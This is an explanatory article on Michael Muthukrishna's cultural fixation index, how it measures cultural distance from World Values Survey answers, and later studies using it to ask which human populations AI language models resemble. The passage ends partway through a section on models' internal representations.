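# Michael Muthukrishna's measure of cultural distance and its use on AI language models

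## Why psychologists needed a measure of cultural distance

Cultural distance is how much two populations differ overall in their values, beliefs and behaviour. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, developed a way to calculate it from survey answers, using a statistic from population genetics. They meant it for psychologists, who had no systematic way to decide which countries to compare. Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Since 2023, other researchers have used the distances to study which human populations these models resemble.

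Michael Muthukrishna, the lead author, is an economic psychologist with professorships at New York University and the London School of Economics (LSE). According to LSE's *Dr Michael Muthukrishna*, his research is about how culture turns individual minds into collective intelligence. His field, cultural evolution, treats culture as something people inherit, much as they inherit genes, and modify. The science magazine Nautilus reported in *The Cultural Distances Between Us* (2020) that Joseph Henrich supervised his doctorate. Henrich had helped start the argument that Muthukrishna's 2020 paper tries to advance.

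### The WEIRD problem

Psychologists usually want to draw conclusions about people in general, but they mostly test whoever is close by. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, introduced the now common term WEIRD for these subjects, who come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. An earlier count of the top journals in six branches of psychology, covering 2003 to 2007, had found that 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples contained only psychology undergraduates. Henrich and colleagues estimated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to become a research subject as a random person from outside the West.

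This would do little harm if people everywhere were much alike in the traits psychologists study. So the 2010 review focused on traits that researchers had assumed were universal, and looked for experiments run in several kinds of society.

Its best example is probably the Ultimatum Game. An experimenter gives one player a sum of real money, and that player offers a share to a second, anonymous player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Purely selfish responders would accept any offer above zero, so selfish proposers would offer as little as possible. Undergraduates in America, Europe and Asia typically offer 40% to 50%, and they often reject offers below about 30%. By the late 1990s some researchers had attributed this to an evolved human sense of fairness. Two linked projects then ran this and related games in 23 small-scale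 societies of foragers, herders and subsistence farmers. In some of the smallest societies people made low offers and nobody rejected them. In almost half of the societies people, unlike undergraduates, also grew more willing to refuse as offers became too generous. Offers rose with a society's involvement in markets and in a world religion, so the undergraduates may have been following norms for dealing with money and strangers that are only a few thousand years old. Americans were at or near the high end on each measure, but the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea made higher average offers in this game.

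The review's other famous example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, has held up less well. In the illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads that point inward and the other in arrowheads that point outward. Fieldwork from the 1960s suggested that American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari did not see the illusion at all. Henrich and colleagues took up the suggestion that growing up among carpentered corners produces the effect. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this is almost certainly false. Other animals are subject to the illusion, and so are people born blind whose sight doctors later restored. The older field data also conflict. In work from 1905, two forest-dwelling groups in India showed a stronger effect than the English did. These problems don't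 affect the bargaining experiments, and the complaint about sampling doesn't depend on any single example, but they are a reason to be careful about how deep the differences go.

### Which countries to compare

Suppose a psychologist finds an effect in Ohio and has the money to test it in two or three other places. The WEIRD critique is a good reason to test it outside the West, but it is little help in choosing where. The label "non-WEIRD" covers everybody else, including people in Seoul, Lagos and the Bolivian Amazon. Ghai, in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy* (2021), objects that people do not sort neatly into two such groups.

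Many researchers went to East Asia, and much of the literature compared China and Japan with the United States and Canada. Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that the exotic appeal of the Far East was part of the reason. Muthukrishna said in LSE's *Measuring cultural differences* (2020) that cultural psychology is about the differences between societies all over the world, "not the difference between China and the U.S.", and that societies also vary internally by class and education.

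No single list of "different" countries would serve everyone, because the useful comparison depends on where the original result came from. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that Yemen is a stronger test than Australia of whether an American result generalizes, while Australia is the stronger test for a result from Turkey.

Many Labs 2, a replication project that reran 28 psychology studies with 15,305 participants in 36 countries, used the two-way split as a measurement. In an exploratory check on whether results differed between WEIRD and less WEIRD places, its organizers scored each country on the five traits in the acronym, averaged the scores and divided the countries at the mean. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* that this put Chile in the same group as Germany and Sweden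 but not Uruguay and Costa Rica, and South Africa in the same group as China and India but not Australia and New Zealand.

Muthukrishna is the senior author of that critique, and the three researchers who wrote the 2010 review also signed it, so the people who introduced the term are objecting to how others used it. They say they meant it as a consciousness-raising device, and the 2010 text does warn readers against treating its contrasts as a single continuum. But when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the data with other measures of culture, effect sizes rose only slightly and the project's conclusions stood. They blame the samples, plausibly, since 39% of the participants were in the United States and every site was either a university or an online platform for paid tasks. A better measure cannot detect cultural variation that is missing from the sample, so the choice of sites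 has to come first. *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* (2025) recommends picking two to five sites that are culturally distant or broadly representative of the trait in question, and lists a distance measure as one way to find them.

### The World Values Survey

Measuring the distance between many pairs of countries requires comparable survey answers from all of them. The obvious source is the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981 as an outgrowth of a European project. National teams repeat the survey roughly every five years and have covered more than 120 societies. They interview residents aged 18 or over in private households, whatever their citizenship or language, usually face to face.

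For the World Values Survey's 2017–2022 round, the organizers asked for an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in those with fewer than two million inhabitants and at least 1,500 in very large and diverse ones. Each team had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. A few countries departed from the rule that interviews be face to face, including the United States, where the team worked online and by telephone. Muthukrishna and colleagues used the two previous rounds. The earlier one, from 2005 to 2009, reached more than 83,000 respondents in 58 countries and societies, by the survey's own count.

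One question is how important family is in the respondent's life, with four possible answers from "very important" to "not at all important". Another is which political goal matters most: giving people more say, maintaining order in the nation, fighting rising prices or protecting freedom of speech. Others are about religion, sex, the law, money, science, the environment and how to bring up children.

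The survey has some weaknesses as a basis for measuring cultural distance. It records what people say they do and believe. People in different societies also answer surveys differently, so a gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" may reflect manners more than conviction. Coverage of Africa and the Middle East is thin. The 2010 review that prompted the work deliberately left out personal values, since everyone already expected those to vary, and covered topics like fairness and perception that psychologists had thought universal. But a distance computed from the WVS is largely a distance in values and attitudes, so the 2020 paper had to test whether it also tracks the psychological differences that worried Henrich and colleagues.

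### What the older measures miss

Scholars had been putting numbers on culture long before 2020. The best-known scheme is that of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who built it from surveys of IBM staff between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede's original dimensions were four:

- individualism, or how far people see themselves as independent rather than as members of a larger whole
- power distance, or how far the less powerful accept that power is unequal
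- masculinity, which on Hofstede's website has to do with social endorsement of the use of force
- uncertainty avoidance, or how badly a society tolerates ambiguity

Long-term orientation and indulgence came later. On each dimension a country gets one score.

Hofstede's scores come from the staff of one American company half a century ago, an odd sample to represent whole nations. Muthukrishna and colleagues' main objection is that each score is an average, which doesn't show how widely opinions vary within a country. This would be a problem even with a perfect sample. Brazil scores 38 on individualism and Turkey 37, and the two are similar on most of the other dimensions, so someone choosing comparison countries from Hofstede's tables might reasonably treat them as interchangeable. Yet beliefs and values vary more among Brazilians than among Turks, and psychologists who study how strictly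 societies enforce their norms put the two countries at opposite ends of the scale.

If everybody in one country rates the importance of obedience at 5 out of 10, while in another country half the people rate it at 1 and half at 9, both countries average 5 even though nobody in the first agrees with anybody in the second. Adding a figure for the spread would help here, but one overall figure would hide differences between topics, since a country can be permissive about religion and strict about sex. For the question about political goals, neither an average nor a spread is meaningful, because answers such as "maintain order" and "protect freedom of speech" can't be averaged. Researchers can only compare the share of people who chose each answer.

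Hofstede's dimensions describe how countries differ, one trait at a time, and leave open how far apart they are altogether. In 1988 two management scholars, Bruce Kogut and Harbir Singh, turned them into a distance, and their index became the most popular of its kind. For countries A and B it is:

distance = the mean, over all dimensions, of (A's score − B's score)² ÷ V

Here V is the variance of countries' average scores on that dimension. Dividing by V keeps a dimension on which countries differ widely from dominating the index. Brazil and Turkey, for example, are one point apart on individualism, so after squaring the difference and dividing by V, that dimension adds almost nothing to the distance between them. Because the index is calculated from national averages, it does not measure disagreement within a country or anything else the averages leave out.

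Another approach is to ask people how different they find another country in things like food, climate and values. This captures their perceptions fairly well, but their answers depend on how much they know about the country.

Economists and political scientists have often avoided surveys of culture and used genes or languages as proxies, reasoning that populations with a recent common ancestry or related languages have had less time to grow apart in their customs. Such data exist for most of the world and do not depend on anybody's opinions, but they can mislead badly. Hong Kong is about forty times closer genetically to China than to Great Britain, yet Muthukrishna and colleagues argue that it is culturally similar to both after a century of British involvement. Muthukrishna told Nautilus that Hong Kong's cultural distances from the two countries are not very different. That comparison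 comes from his own measure, so it is not independent proof that the genetic measure is wrong, but Hong Kong's history makes his conclusion plausible.

Linguistic distance is a better measure, because language is a core part of culture and people without a common language have trouble learning each other's ideas. Researchers estimate it from a family tree of languages or by comparing a short list of basic words. Both methods are too coarse to separate some countries. English is the main language in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, so a language tree reveals almost nothing about how their cultures differ.

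### Culture as a second inheritance

Using a genetic statistic on survey answers makes sense if culture spreads in something like the way genes do, as the theory of cultural evolution holds. Muthukrishna explained the theory to Nautilus with the example of a once-in-a-lifetime drought. Nobody of working age has lived through one, but a grandmother remembers that when she was a child everyone walked past the forest to the mountain and found water. Her knowledge saves people who could not have worked this out themselves. People learn most of what they know from others, often without understanding why it works, and they tend to copy whoever seems successful or whatever the majority does. Over generations, this gives each population its own mix of beliefs and habits.

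On this view, a certain proportion of a population holds each belief about obedience or God, just as a certain proportion carries each variant of a gene. Geneticists already had a tool for comparing such proportions, the fixation index, which measures how separate groups are by how far they depart from what one would expect if all their members mated at random as a single population. Groups stay culturally separate because people learn mainly from those around them. Because the index compares whole distributions, it can detect the kind of difference between Brazil and Turkey that Hofstede's averages miss, and it can handle answers that have no natural order.

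Adrian Bell, the second author of the 2020 paper, had already applied the index to survey answers with two colleagues in 2009, though only for neighbouring countries. Survey answers are less like genes than the mathematics might suggest. A gene variant is itself inherited, whereas a survey answer is more like height, a trait produced jointly by upbringing, genes and personal experience. Muthukrishna and colleagues concede this, but reply that the expressed differences are arguably what psychologists want to compare anyway.

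## How the cultural fixation index works and what it found

Muthukrishna and colleagues treat a survey much as a geneticist treats a genome. Each question corresponds to a location on the genome, such as the site of the main gene for eye colour, and each possible answer to a variant of that gene. Their measure, the cultural fixation index or CFST, uses only survey answers and compares how common each one is in two populations. They calculate it for each question, then average the results to get the cultural distance between the two populations.

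### From survey answers to a distance

The 2020 distances come from the WVS rounds of 2005–2009 and 2010–2014, which together contain answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, home to about 85% of the world's population. Muthukrishna and colleagues kept the questions about values, beliefs and behaviour that they judged people could learn from one another. They dropped demographic questions, such as age and sex, and questions specific to one region, such as confidence in the North American Free Trade Agreement. In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) applied the same selection to the later round alone and had 189 questions. The 2020 team published its list of questions and its code so that other researchers could make a different selection.

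The team next merged graded answers into at most four groups per question, so that differences in how people habitually answer surveys would not be mistaken for differences in belief. On the importance of family, "very important" and "rather important" became one answer, and the two negative options became another. If a question had a midpoint, the team kept it as a third answer. For attendance at religious services, seven options became four, ranging from weekly or more often to never.

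The merged answers record which side people are on but not how strongly they feel. Suppose 90% of people in one country call family "very important" and 10% "rather important", while in another country the shares are reversed. After merging, everybody in both countries counts as giving the same answer, so the distance on that question is zero. Muthukrishna and colleagues accept this loss of detail because they can't tell a stronger belief from a habit of answering more strongly.

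Merging does not help if people in different countries understand a question differently. Researchers who use international surveys of values disagree about how much this matters. Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that a set of questions failing the usual statistical tests of equivalence between countries is inconclusive and has little practical consequence. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of the key arguments for this view are wrong. Neither side was writing about CFST, but the dispute affects it because the index counts different understandings of a question as cultural differences.

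With the answers simplified, the formula for one question is:

CFST = (HT − Hg) ÷ HT

HT is the chance that two people picked at random from both populations combined give different answers. Hg is the same chance for two people picked from the same population. If each answer is equally common in both populations, HT and Hg are equal and the index is 0. If everyone in one population says yes and everyone in the other says no, two people from the same population never differ, so Hg is 0 and the index is 1.

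Most real questions fall in between. Take two populations of equal size, with two thirds answering yes in one and one third in the other:

- In the combined population half the people say yes, so HT = (1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 0.5.
- Within either population, Hg = (2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 0.444.
- The index is (0.5 − 0.444) ÷ 0.5 = 0.11.

About 11% of the variation in answers therefore lies between the populations and 89% within them. The *cultFST* function in AnthroTools, a software package for anthropologists, divides the variance between groups by the total variance and gives the same 0.11. When a question has three or more possible answers, the chance that two people differ is one minus the sum of the squared shares of people giving each answer. The order of the answers doesn't affect this, so the index can handle a question like the one about political goals.

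CFST takes questions one at a time, so it loses information about which beliefs go together. De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti (2020), in *Cultures as networks of cultural traits*, imagine two countries in which half the people believe in God and half trust others. In the first country all the believers trust others, and in the second none of them do. Any measure that compares only the shares, including CFST, gives these countries a distance of zero. De Benedictis and colleagues were criticizing measures of cultural distance in general, and they built one with a separate component for links between beliefs. Across 54 countries, that component had almost no correlation (−.03) with an older index built from average answers, so the links seem to be a real and separate kind of difference.

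Liew and colleagues object that CFST shows how large a difference is but not why it exists. This is true of the overall average, but researchers can also calculate the index for a few questions at a time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cultural and Psychological Distance* explains that users of the 2020 team's website can compare countries separately on politics, law, sexuality or money.

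### Distances from the United States and China

Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated every country's distance from the United States, which they call the American scale, and every country's distance from China. Some of their results:

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
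| Zambia | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| Hong Kong | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Colombia | 0.102 | 0.182 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Canada is culturally the closest country to the United States, and Egypt is the farthest. The order of the countries in between does not follow the WEIRD label. Norway is farther away than Zambia and slightly farther than Japan. Religion is probably part of the reason, since Americans are unusually religious for a rich Western population. Liew and colleagues found that belief in hell tended to stand out as a difference between the United States and other WEIRD countries, such as Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

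Japan, which psychologists often contrast with the United States, is only about half as culturally distant from it as Egypt is. Egypt is the most distant country measured so far but may not remain so, because the 2020 team expects the range of distances to widen as researchers survey more of Africa and the Middle East.

Two countries at the same cultural distance from the United States need not be close to each other. Sweden and Colombia are at similar distances from both the United States and China, but the distance between them is 0.261, more than that between Egypt and the United States. Similarly, Colombia and Britain are about equally far from the United States geographically but far from each other. Cultures can differ in many more directions than locations can, because countries can differ on every question in the survey. For the same reason, the American scale is an imperfect stand-in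 for distance from the West in general. It correlates at .94 with a scale centred on Canada but at .83 with one centred on Britain.

All the distances on both lists are below 0.3, out of a possible 1. Muthukrishna told Nautilus that this means people around the world have more in common than differences. He said a country at 0.7 would be like "a cultural Galapagos", where people didn't love their children and spent all their time swimming.

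These numbers represent larger differences than they may suggest. On a yes/no question that splits the combined population evenly, the distance is the square of the gap between the two populations' shares, so the gap of one third in the example above gives one ninth. A distance of 0.15, like the one between the United States and China, would result if 69% of one population and 31% of the other said yes to every such question. Egypt's 0.234 corresponds to 74% and 26%.

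Small differences on many questions can also, taken together, distinguish people from different countries. Liew and colleagues trained a machine-learning model for each pair of countries to predict which of the two a respondent came from, then tested it on people whose answers were not used in training. For pairs that included the United States, the models were right 95.5% of the time on average.

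Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, point out that nothing in the mathematics makes a value of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.6 large or small. Bell is also the second author of the 2020 paper. They argue that a value has a definite meaning only within a model of how people interact. In the standard model of altruism, a helper gives up c to produce a benefit b for the group, and altruism can spread if the index is greater than c ÷ b. At an index of 0.1, the benefit has to be more than ten times what the helper gives up. Consistent with this model, Kenyan herders are more willing to cooperate with hypothetical strangers from groups at a smaller cultural distance. But the rule does not apply to situations where the best choice depends on what others are doing, such as which side of the road to drive on. Beheim and Bell find that in some of these situations, a higher index makes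 it harder for behaviour that benefits the group to spread. The average of a whole survey has no comparable threshold, so the distances are most informative when compared with one another.

### Regions within countries

The 2020 team also measured the cultural distances between regions within four large populations, using only regions with at least 100 survey respondents. The average distance was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Chance differences between samples of 100 people would produce an index of about 0.005, which could explain part of the American figure but very little of the Indian one.

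India's regions are on average farther from each other than India as a whole is from the United States (0.093). This can happen because the national figure pools the regions, and their differences partly cancel out. A psychologist who repeats an American experiment in one Indian city therefore learns less about India than the national distance might suggest. The same is probably true of classes, religions and ethnic groups, which Muthukrishna and colleagues left for later work.

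### Cultural and genetic distance

CFST borrows its mathematics from genetics but follows genetic distance only weakly. Hong Kong, for example, is genetically almost identical to China, with a fixation index of about 0.001. Its CFST from China is 0.085, which is greater than South Korea's (0.073) or Vietnam's and almost as great as Hong Kong's CFST from the United States.

To see whether Hong Kong was an exception, Muthukrishna and colleagues correlated their cultural distances with published genetic distances for 74 countries, once weighting each country's ethnic groups by size and once counting only the largest group. The correlations were .21 and .17 for distance from the United States, low enough to be due to chance, and .37 and .38 for distance from China. Even for China, genetic distance accounts for only about 14% of the variation in cultural distance.

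The team finds these numbers reassuring because the distances correlate in the right direction with older proxies for culture, but considers the link too weak to justify economists' use of genes as a proxy for culture. The second conclusion is much better supported than the first. A correlation of about .2 is not much evidence that CFST measures culture well, and neither of the two linguistic measures correlated reliably with the American scale.

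### How much the distances depend on the questions

The team tested whether the results depended on particular questions by removing a random half of the questions and recalculating the distances, repeating this 10,000 times. The new distances from the United States correlated at .95 with the originals and typically deviated from them by 0.013. For distances from China, the correlation was .87 and the typical deviation was 0.026.

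Muthukrishna and colleagues explain this by arguing that beliefs cluster, because people who share sources of information and copy the same successful people end up sharing many opinions. In Nautilus, Muthukrishna gives the example that people who believe in homeopathy often oppose vaccines, although both treatments involve taking a little of something harmful. If beliefs cluster like this, a survey doesn't have to cover everything.

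The test supports the broad order of countries more than their exact places. A deviation of 0.026 is as large as Canada's distance from the United States, so neighbours on the list could easily change places. Removing questions at random also keeps the mix of topics roughly the same, and a survey with a different mix might give different results. Liew and colleagues found that the question that most separated China from each other country was about religion in 69.5% of the comparisons. For the United States, it was most often whether the respondent had signed a petition.

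Changing the statistic also affects the results. Liew and colleagues used the accuracy of their models as another measure of distance, reasoning that people from distant cultures should be easier to tell apart. Their distances correlated with CFST at .76 for the United States and .63 for China. This is fairly good agreement, but it is not an independent check, because they used the later of the same two survey rounds and merged the answers in the same way. Some countries also ranked very differently. India is closer to the United States than Japan is by CFST, but it was among the four most distant countries by model accuracy. Sweden is far from China by CFST but was among the four closest by model accuracy.

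### What the distances predict

The 2020 team tested whether distances in values also track wider psychological differences by comparing them with other measures, including some of actual behaviour. Two of these were how often people in different countries returned lost wallets and how many parking tickets United Nations diplomats in New York left unpaid at a time when immunity protected them from any penalty. The national averages for unpaid tickets ranged from 0 to 249 per diplomat.

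| Measure | Correlation with distance from the United States | Correlation with distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism (Hofstede) | −.51 | −.02 |
| Voluntary blood donations | −.50 | −.34 |
| Lost wallets returned, no money inside | −.53 | .32 |
| Lost wallets returned, money inside | −.49 | .23 |
| Diplomats' unpaid parking tickets | .40 | .14 |
| Long-term orientation (Hofstede) | −.23 | −.55 |

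In countries culturally farther from the United States, people tend to be less individualist, donate less blood and return fewer lost wallets. A correlation of .5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries. These correlations don't control for other factors, so wealth or the quality of government could explain some of them.

The highest correlations in the paper, up to −.81, are with an index of how loosely societies enforce their norms. They are less impressive than they look because that index comes from the spread of answers in an earlier round of the WVS. Muthukrishna and colleagues removed two other comparisons, on obedience and creativity, for this reason but kept this one. A measure of strictness from a separate survey had a weaker correlation of .41 across 25 countries.

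Distance from China predicts much less. Muthukrishna and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that WEIRD societies, especially the United States, may really be psychological outliers, so distance from them matters more than distance from elsewhere. The other is that Western researchers may have chosen to measure traits that seemed odd to them compared with home. If Chinese psychologists had dominated the field, they might have filled the textbooks with traits that vary with distance from China.

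The correlations can't settle this, because the comparison measures have the same problem. The team chose blood donation, parking tickets and wallets largely because earlier work had suggested that these behaviours had WEIRD origins. At least one trait, long-term orientation, tracks distance from China instead. Liew and colleagues found the same imbalance with their own distance measures, and they suspect that the researchers' choices explain it.

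Using only ten questions about personal values, their models distinguished Japanese from American respondents with 73% accuracy and Chinese from American respondents with 75%. Accuracy was 82% for Japanese and Chinese respondents, whom psychologists seldom compare and researchers often group together as East Asian.

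## Which populations language models resemble

Muthukrishna and colleagues built the American scale to compare human populations. Three years later, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) at Harvard used it to study GPT, the family of language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Which Humans?* was a response to AI researchers who reported "human-level" performance without specifying which humans they meant. Atari, Xue and colleagues concluded that GPT most resembles people from WEIRD societies.

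Atari and colleagues, including Henrich, released *Which Humans?* as a preprint in September 2023, and Henrich's website still listed it as one in August 2026. Henrich also co-wrote the 2020 paper, but Muthukrishna is not an author of this study. The main text identifies the model only as "GPT", without a version, which makes the results hard to compare with later ones.

### GPT as one more country

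Atari and colleagues used the 2017–2022 WVS round, with answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories. They asked GPT the survey's questions and collected 1,000 responses to each, for a sample about as large as a country's. After they cleaned the data, 262 variables remained.

"Which Humans?" first grouped the populations by how similar their answers were overall, treating GPT as one more population. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and then to a cluster that included Canada, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. Uruguay doesn't fit the WEIRD label neatly, since Many Labs 2 had classed it as less WEIRD.

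For each country, the team calculated the correlation between people's average answers and GPT's across all the variables. They then compared these correlations with the countries' cultural distances from the United States (the American scale), which were available for 49 countries. The more culturally distant a country was from the United States, the less GPT resembled its people (r = −.70). Distance therefore accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance. The relationship held when the team used ranks instead (−.72) and when they allowed for similarities among countries in the same region.

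Atari and colleagues also gave GPT two psychological tasks. In the first, a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two most closely related. They can pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, or shampoo with hair because one is used on the other. People in WEIRD societies pair words by category more often than others do. The team gave GPT 20 such sets 1,100 times and compared its choices with those of 31 human populations, nearly all of them tested through a website. GPT came closest to people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. On the scale of cultural distance from the United States, Sweden is as far away as Japan, so this result is better evidence that GPT resembles WEIRD people than that it resembles Americans.

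In the second task, people complete sentences that begin "I am". Those in WEIRD societies tend to name personal traits, such as being hard-working, while others more often mention their relatives and social roles. The team asked GPT to list ten ways "an average person" might complete the sentence, and it mostly named personal traits, as people in WEIRD societies do. GPT's question was slightly different, though, because people doing the task describe themselves.

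### What the correlation measures

The figure of −.70 that Atari and colleagues report comes entirely from the survey answers, so it is evidence about values and attitudes. They report no correlation between the American scale and either task. In their abstract, however, they describe the figure as being about GPT's performance on "cognitive psychological tasks", so someone who reads only the abstract could easily take it for a finding about how GPT reasons.

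The team also never calculated CFST for GPT itself, so GPT has no position on the American scale, and the study can't show whether it is as close to the United States as Canada is. They could have calculated it, because 1,000 responses to a question are enough to estimate how often GPT gives each answer. Instead they compared averages, a practice that Muthukrishna and colleagues had criticized in older measures of culture. Averages hide how much answers vary, and models' answers tend to vary less than people's. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when models answered as a "typical person", their responses were much more concentrated than those of human respondents.

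Another problem is that both variables in the correlation come from the WVS. The cultural distances use the rounds of 2005–2014 and the resemblance scores use the round of 2017–2022, but people in countries that answered like Americans in 2010 probably still do. If GPT also answers like Americans, it will almost inevitably resemble other countries less the more they differ from the United States. The correlation therefore adds little to the finding that GPT is closest to the United States.

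*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a later Google study, uses the American scale but avoids this circularity by drawing on a separate survey, in which people in nine countries described what mattered most in their culture. The team sorted the replies into topics such as cuisine, architecture and religious rituals, then checked whether language models emphasized the same topics when describing those countries. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched the replies less well for countries culturally farther from the United States, while Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant trend. Nine countries are too few for firm conclusions, and the team used Gemini models to sort both the human replies and the models' descriptions, which might have favoured Gemini. Still, the results for the other two models are some evidence that the pattern extends beyond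 the WVS.

Americans may be the people GPT resembles most, but on some combinations of questions it doesn't resemble any population in the survey. Atari and colleagues condensed the survey into fewer components, each combining questions on which populations tend to differ together. GPT was near the WEIRD countries on the two most important components, which together cover 34.3% of the variation, but it was an outlier from the human populations on the third and fourth.

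### Western or rich

Atari and colleagues also compared GPT's resemblance to each country with three measures of development. The correlations were .85 for the United Nations' Human Development Index, .85 for income per person and .69 for the share of people who use the internet. The team presented these as a check on the main result, since WEIRD countries are developed, rich and connected. But a correlation of .85 accounts for about 72% of the variation, compared with 49% for cultural distance. By these figures, a country's wealth predicts how much GPT resembles its people better than cultural distance does.

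The two explanations lead to different predictions for some countries. Norway is farther from the United States than Zambia on the American scale, so GPT should resemble Zambians more if cultural distance explains the resemblance, and Norwegians more if wealth does. Atari and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other.

Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, came closer to such a test by giving each country a separate score for each letter of WEIRD. They classed each country as Western or not, and scored the other four letters by years of schooling, industrial performance, national income per person and political rights. They asked GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 WVS questions and compared its answers with those of people in 64 countries and territories. Unlike Atari and colleagues, they compared whole distributions of answers, using the probability the model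 gave to each option.

All five scores were related to how closely the model matched a country, but only two remained significant when Qi and colleagues considered them together. "Rich" was the strongest predictor, with a standardized coefficient of −0.47 (negative because richer countries were closer to the model). "Western" followed at −0.32 and only just reached significance (p = .047). The model also represented some non-Western populations relatively well, including those of East Asia and Russia. Testing a model only on Americans and Japanese would therefore miss most of the people it represents badly.

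This result comes from one old model, which Qi and colleagues chose because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more questions and gave nearly all the probability to one answer. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), which covers several models, favours the overall WEIRD score as a predictor of differences between countries, so the ranking of the letters may not carry over to other models. Henrich has also argued against splitting the acronym into its letters, since he and his co-authors never meant each letter as a separate theory. That is a good reason not to treat "rich" as a cause, but it doesn't make income a worse predictor.

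The usual explanation for the bias is that people in rich Western countries wrote most of the text on which companies train their models. Qi and colleagues tested this indirectly, because OpenAI doesn't publish the national origins of its training data. Ratings of internet freedom accounted for part of the effect of being rich or Western, but the share of the population online did not account for a significant part. Much of the effect remained unexplained. That remainder could come from the people companies hire to rate models' answers during training, but Qi and colleagues could not measure their influence.

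### Models made outside the United States

If training text and human raters shape a model's values, a Chinese or Polish company might produce a model closer to its own population. Czolgowski and Iyasele (September 2026) tested this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* with Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B-v3 and Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They described 63 kinds of people to each model, by country, sex, age and education, and asked it to answer as each of them how important God is in their life, from 1 to 10. Because the latest WVS round did not include Poland, they used Slovakia in its place.

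The table shows how far the models' answers were from people's answers, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means opposite ends of the scale.

| Model | Chinese respondents | Slovak respondents | American respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B-v3 (Poland) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

No model did best on its home population, and the Chinese model, Qwen, did worst on Chinese respondents. More than half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, but Qwen usually answered 7 or 8 for them.

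The Gemma figures are doubtful. Czolgowski and Iyasele write that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every kind of person, whatever the country. The average Chinese answer is 2.8, and the distance can't be smaller than the gap between the averages. Gemma's distance from the Chinese respondents should therefore be well above 0.4, but the reported figure is 0.20. The study also covers only one question, on religion, the topic that most often separates China from other countries in the WVS. And because the models were imitating particular people, the study tests their knowledge of Chinese believers and non-believers more than their own leanings.

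Studies of models' default answers also suggest that a developer's nationality matters little. *The American Ghost in the Machine*, published in December 2025, compared several models with six countries. When the prompt named no country, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 was closest to the United States, at a distance of 52, compared with 153 from France and 258 from China, the farthest of the six. OpenAI's GPT-5 was also closest to the United States, at 87.

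Other researchers place models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses ten survey questions to locate countries along two dimensions, one from concern with survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, since revised) covers five versions of GPT released between 2020 and 2024, all of which landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, did the same with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, were all in the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries are.

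The exact positions were much less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad reworded the instructions, changed their tone and repeated the questions. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, the resulting variation was larger than the typical difference between models. Changing only the tone moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. Two sizes of the same Chinese model, Qwen2.5, were more than four units apart. Asking a question 1,000 times, as Atari and colleagues did, averages out random variation but not the effect of wording. The claim that a model leans Western is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it is closer to Germany than to Canada.

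### How models represent countries internally

All these studies rely on models' answers. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (October 2026) instead studied models' internal states, the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B, whose internal states are open to researchers. They wrote 9,261 everyday situations based on descriptions of customs in 75 countries, such as a host deciding whether to open a present in front of the guest. They then measured how much naming the country in the prompt changed the model's internal state just before it answered.

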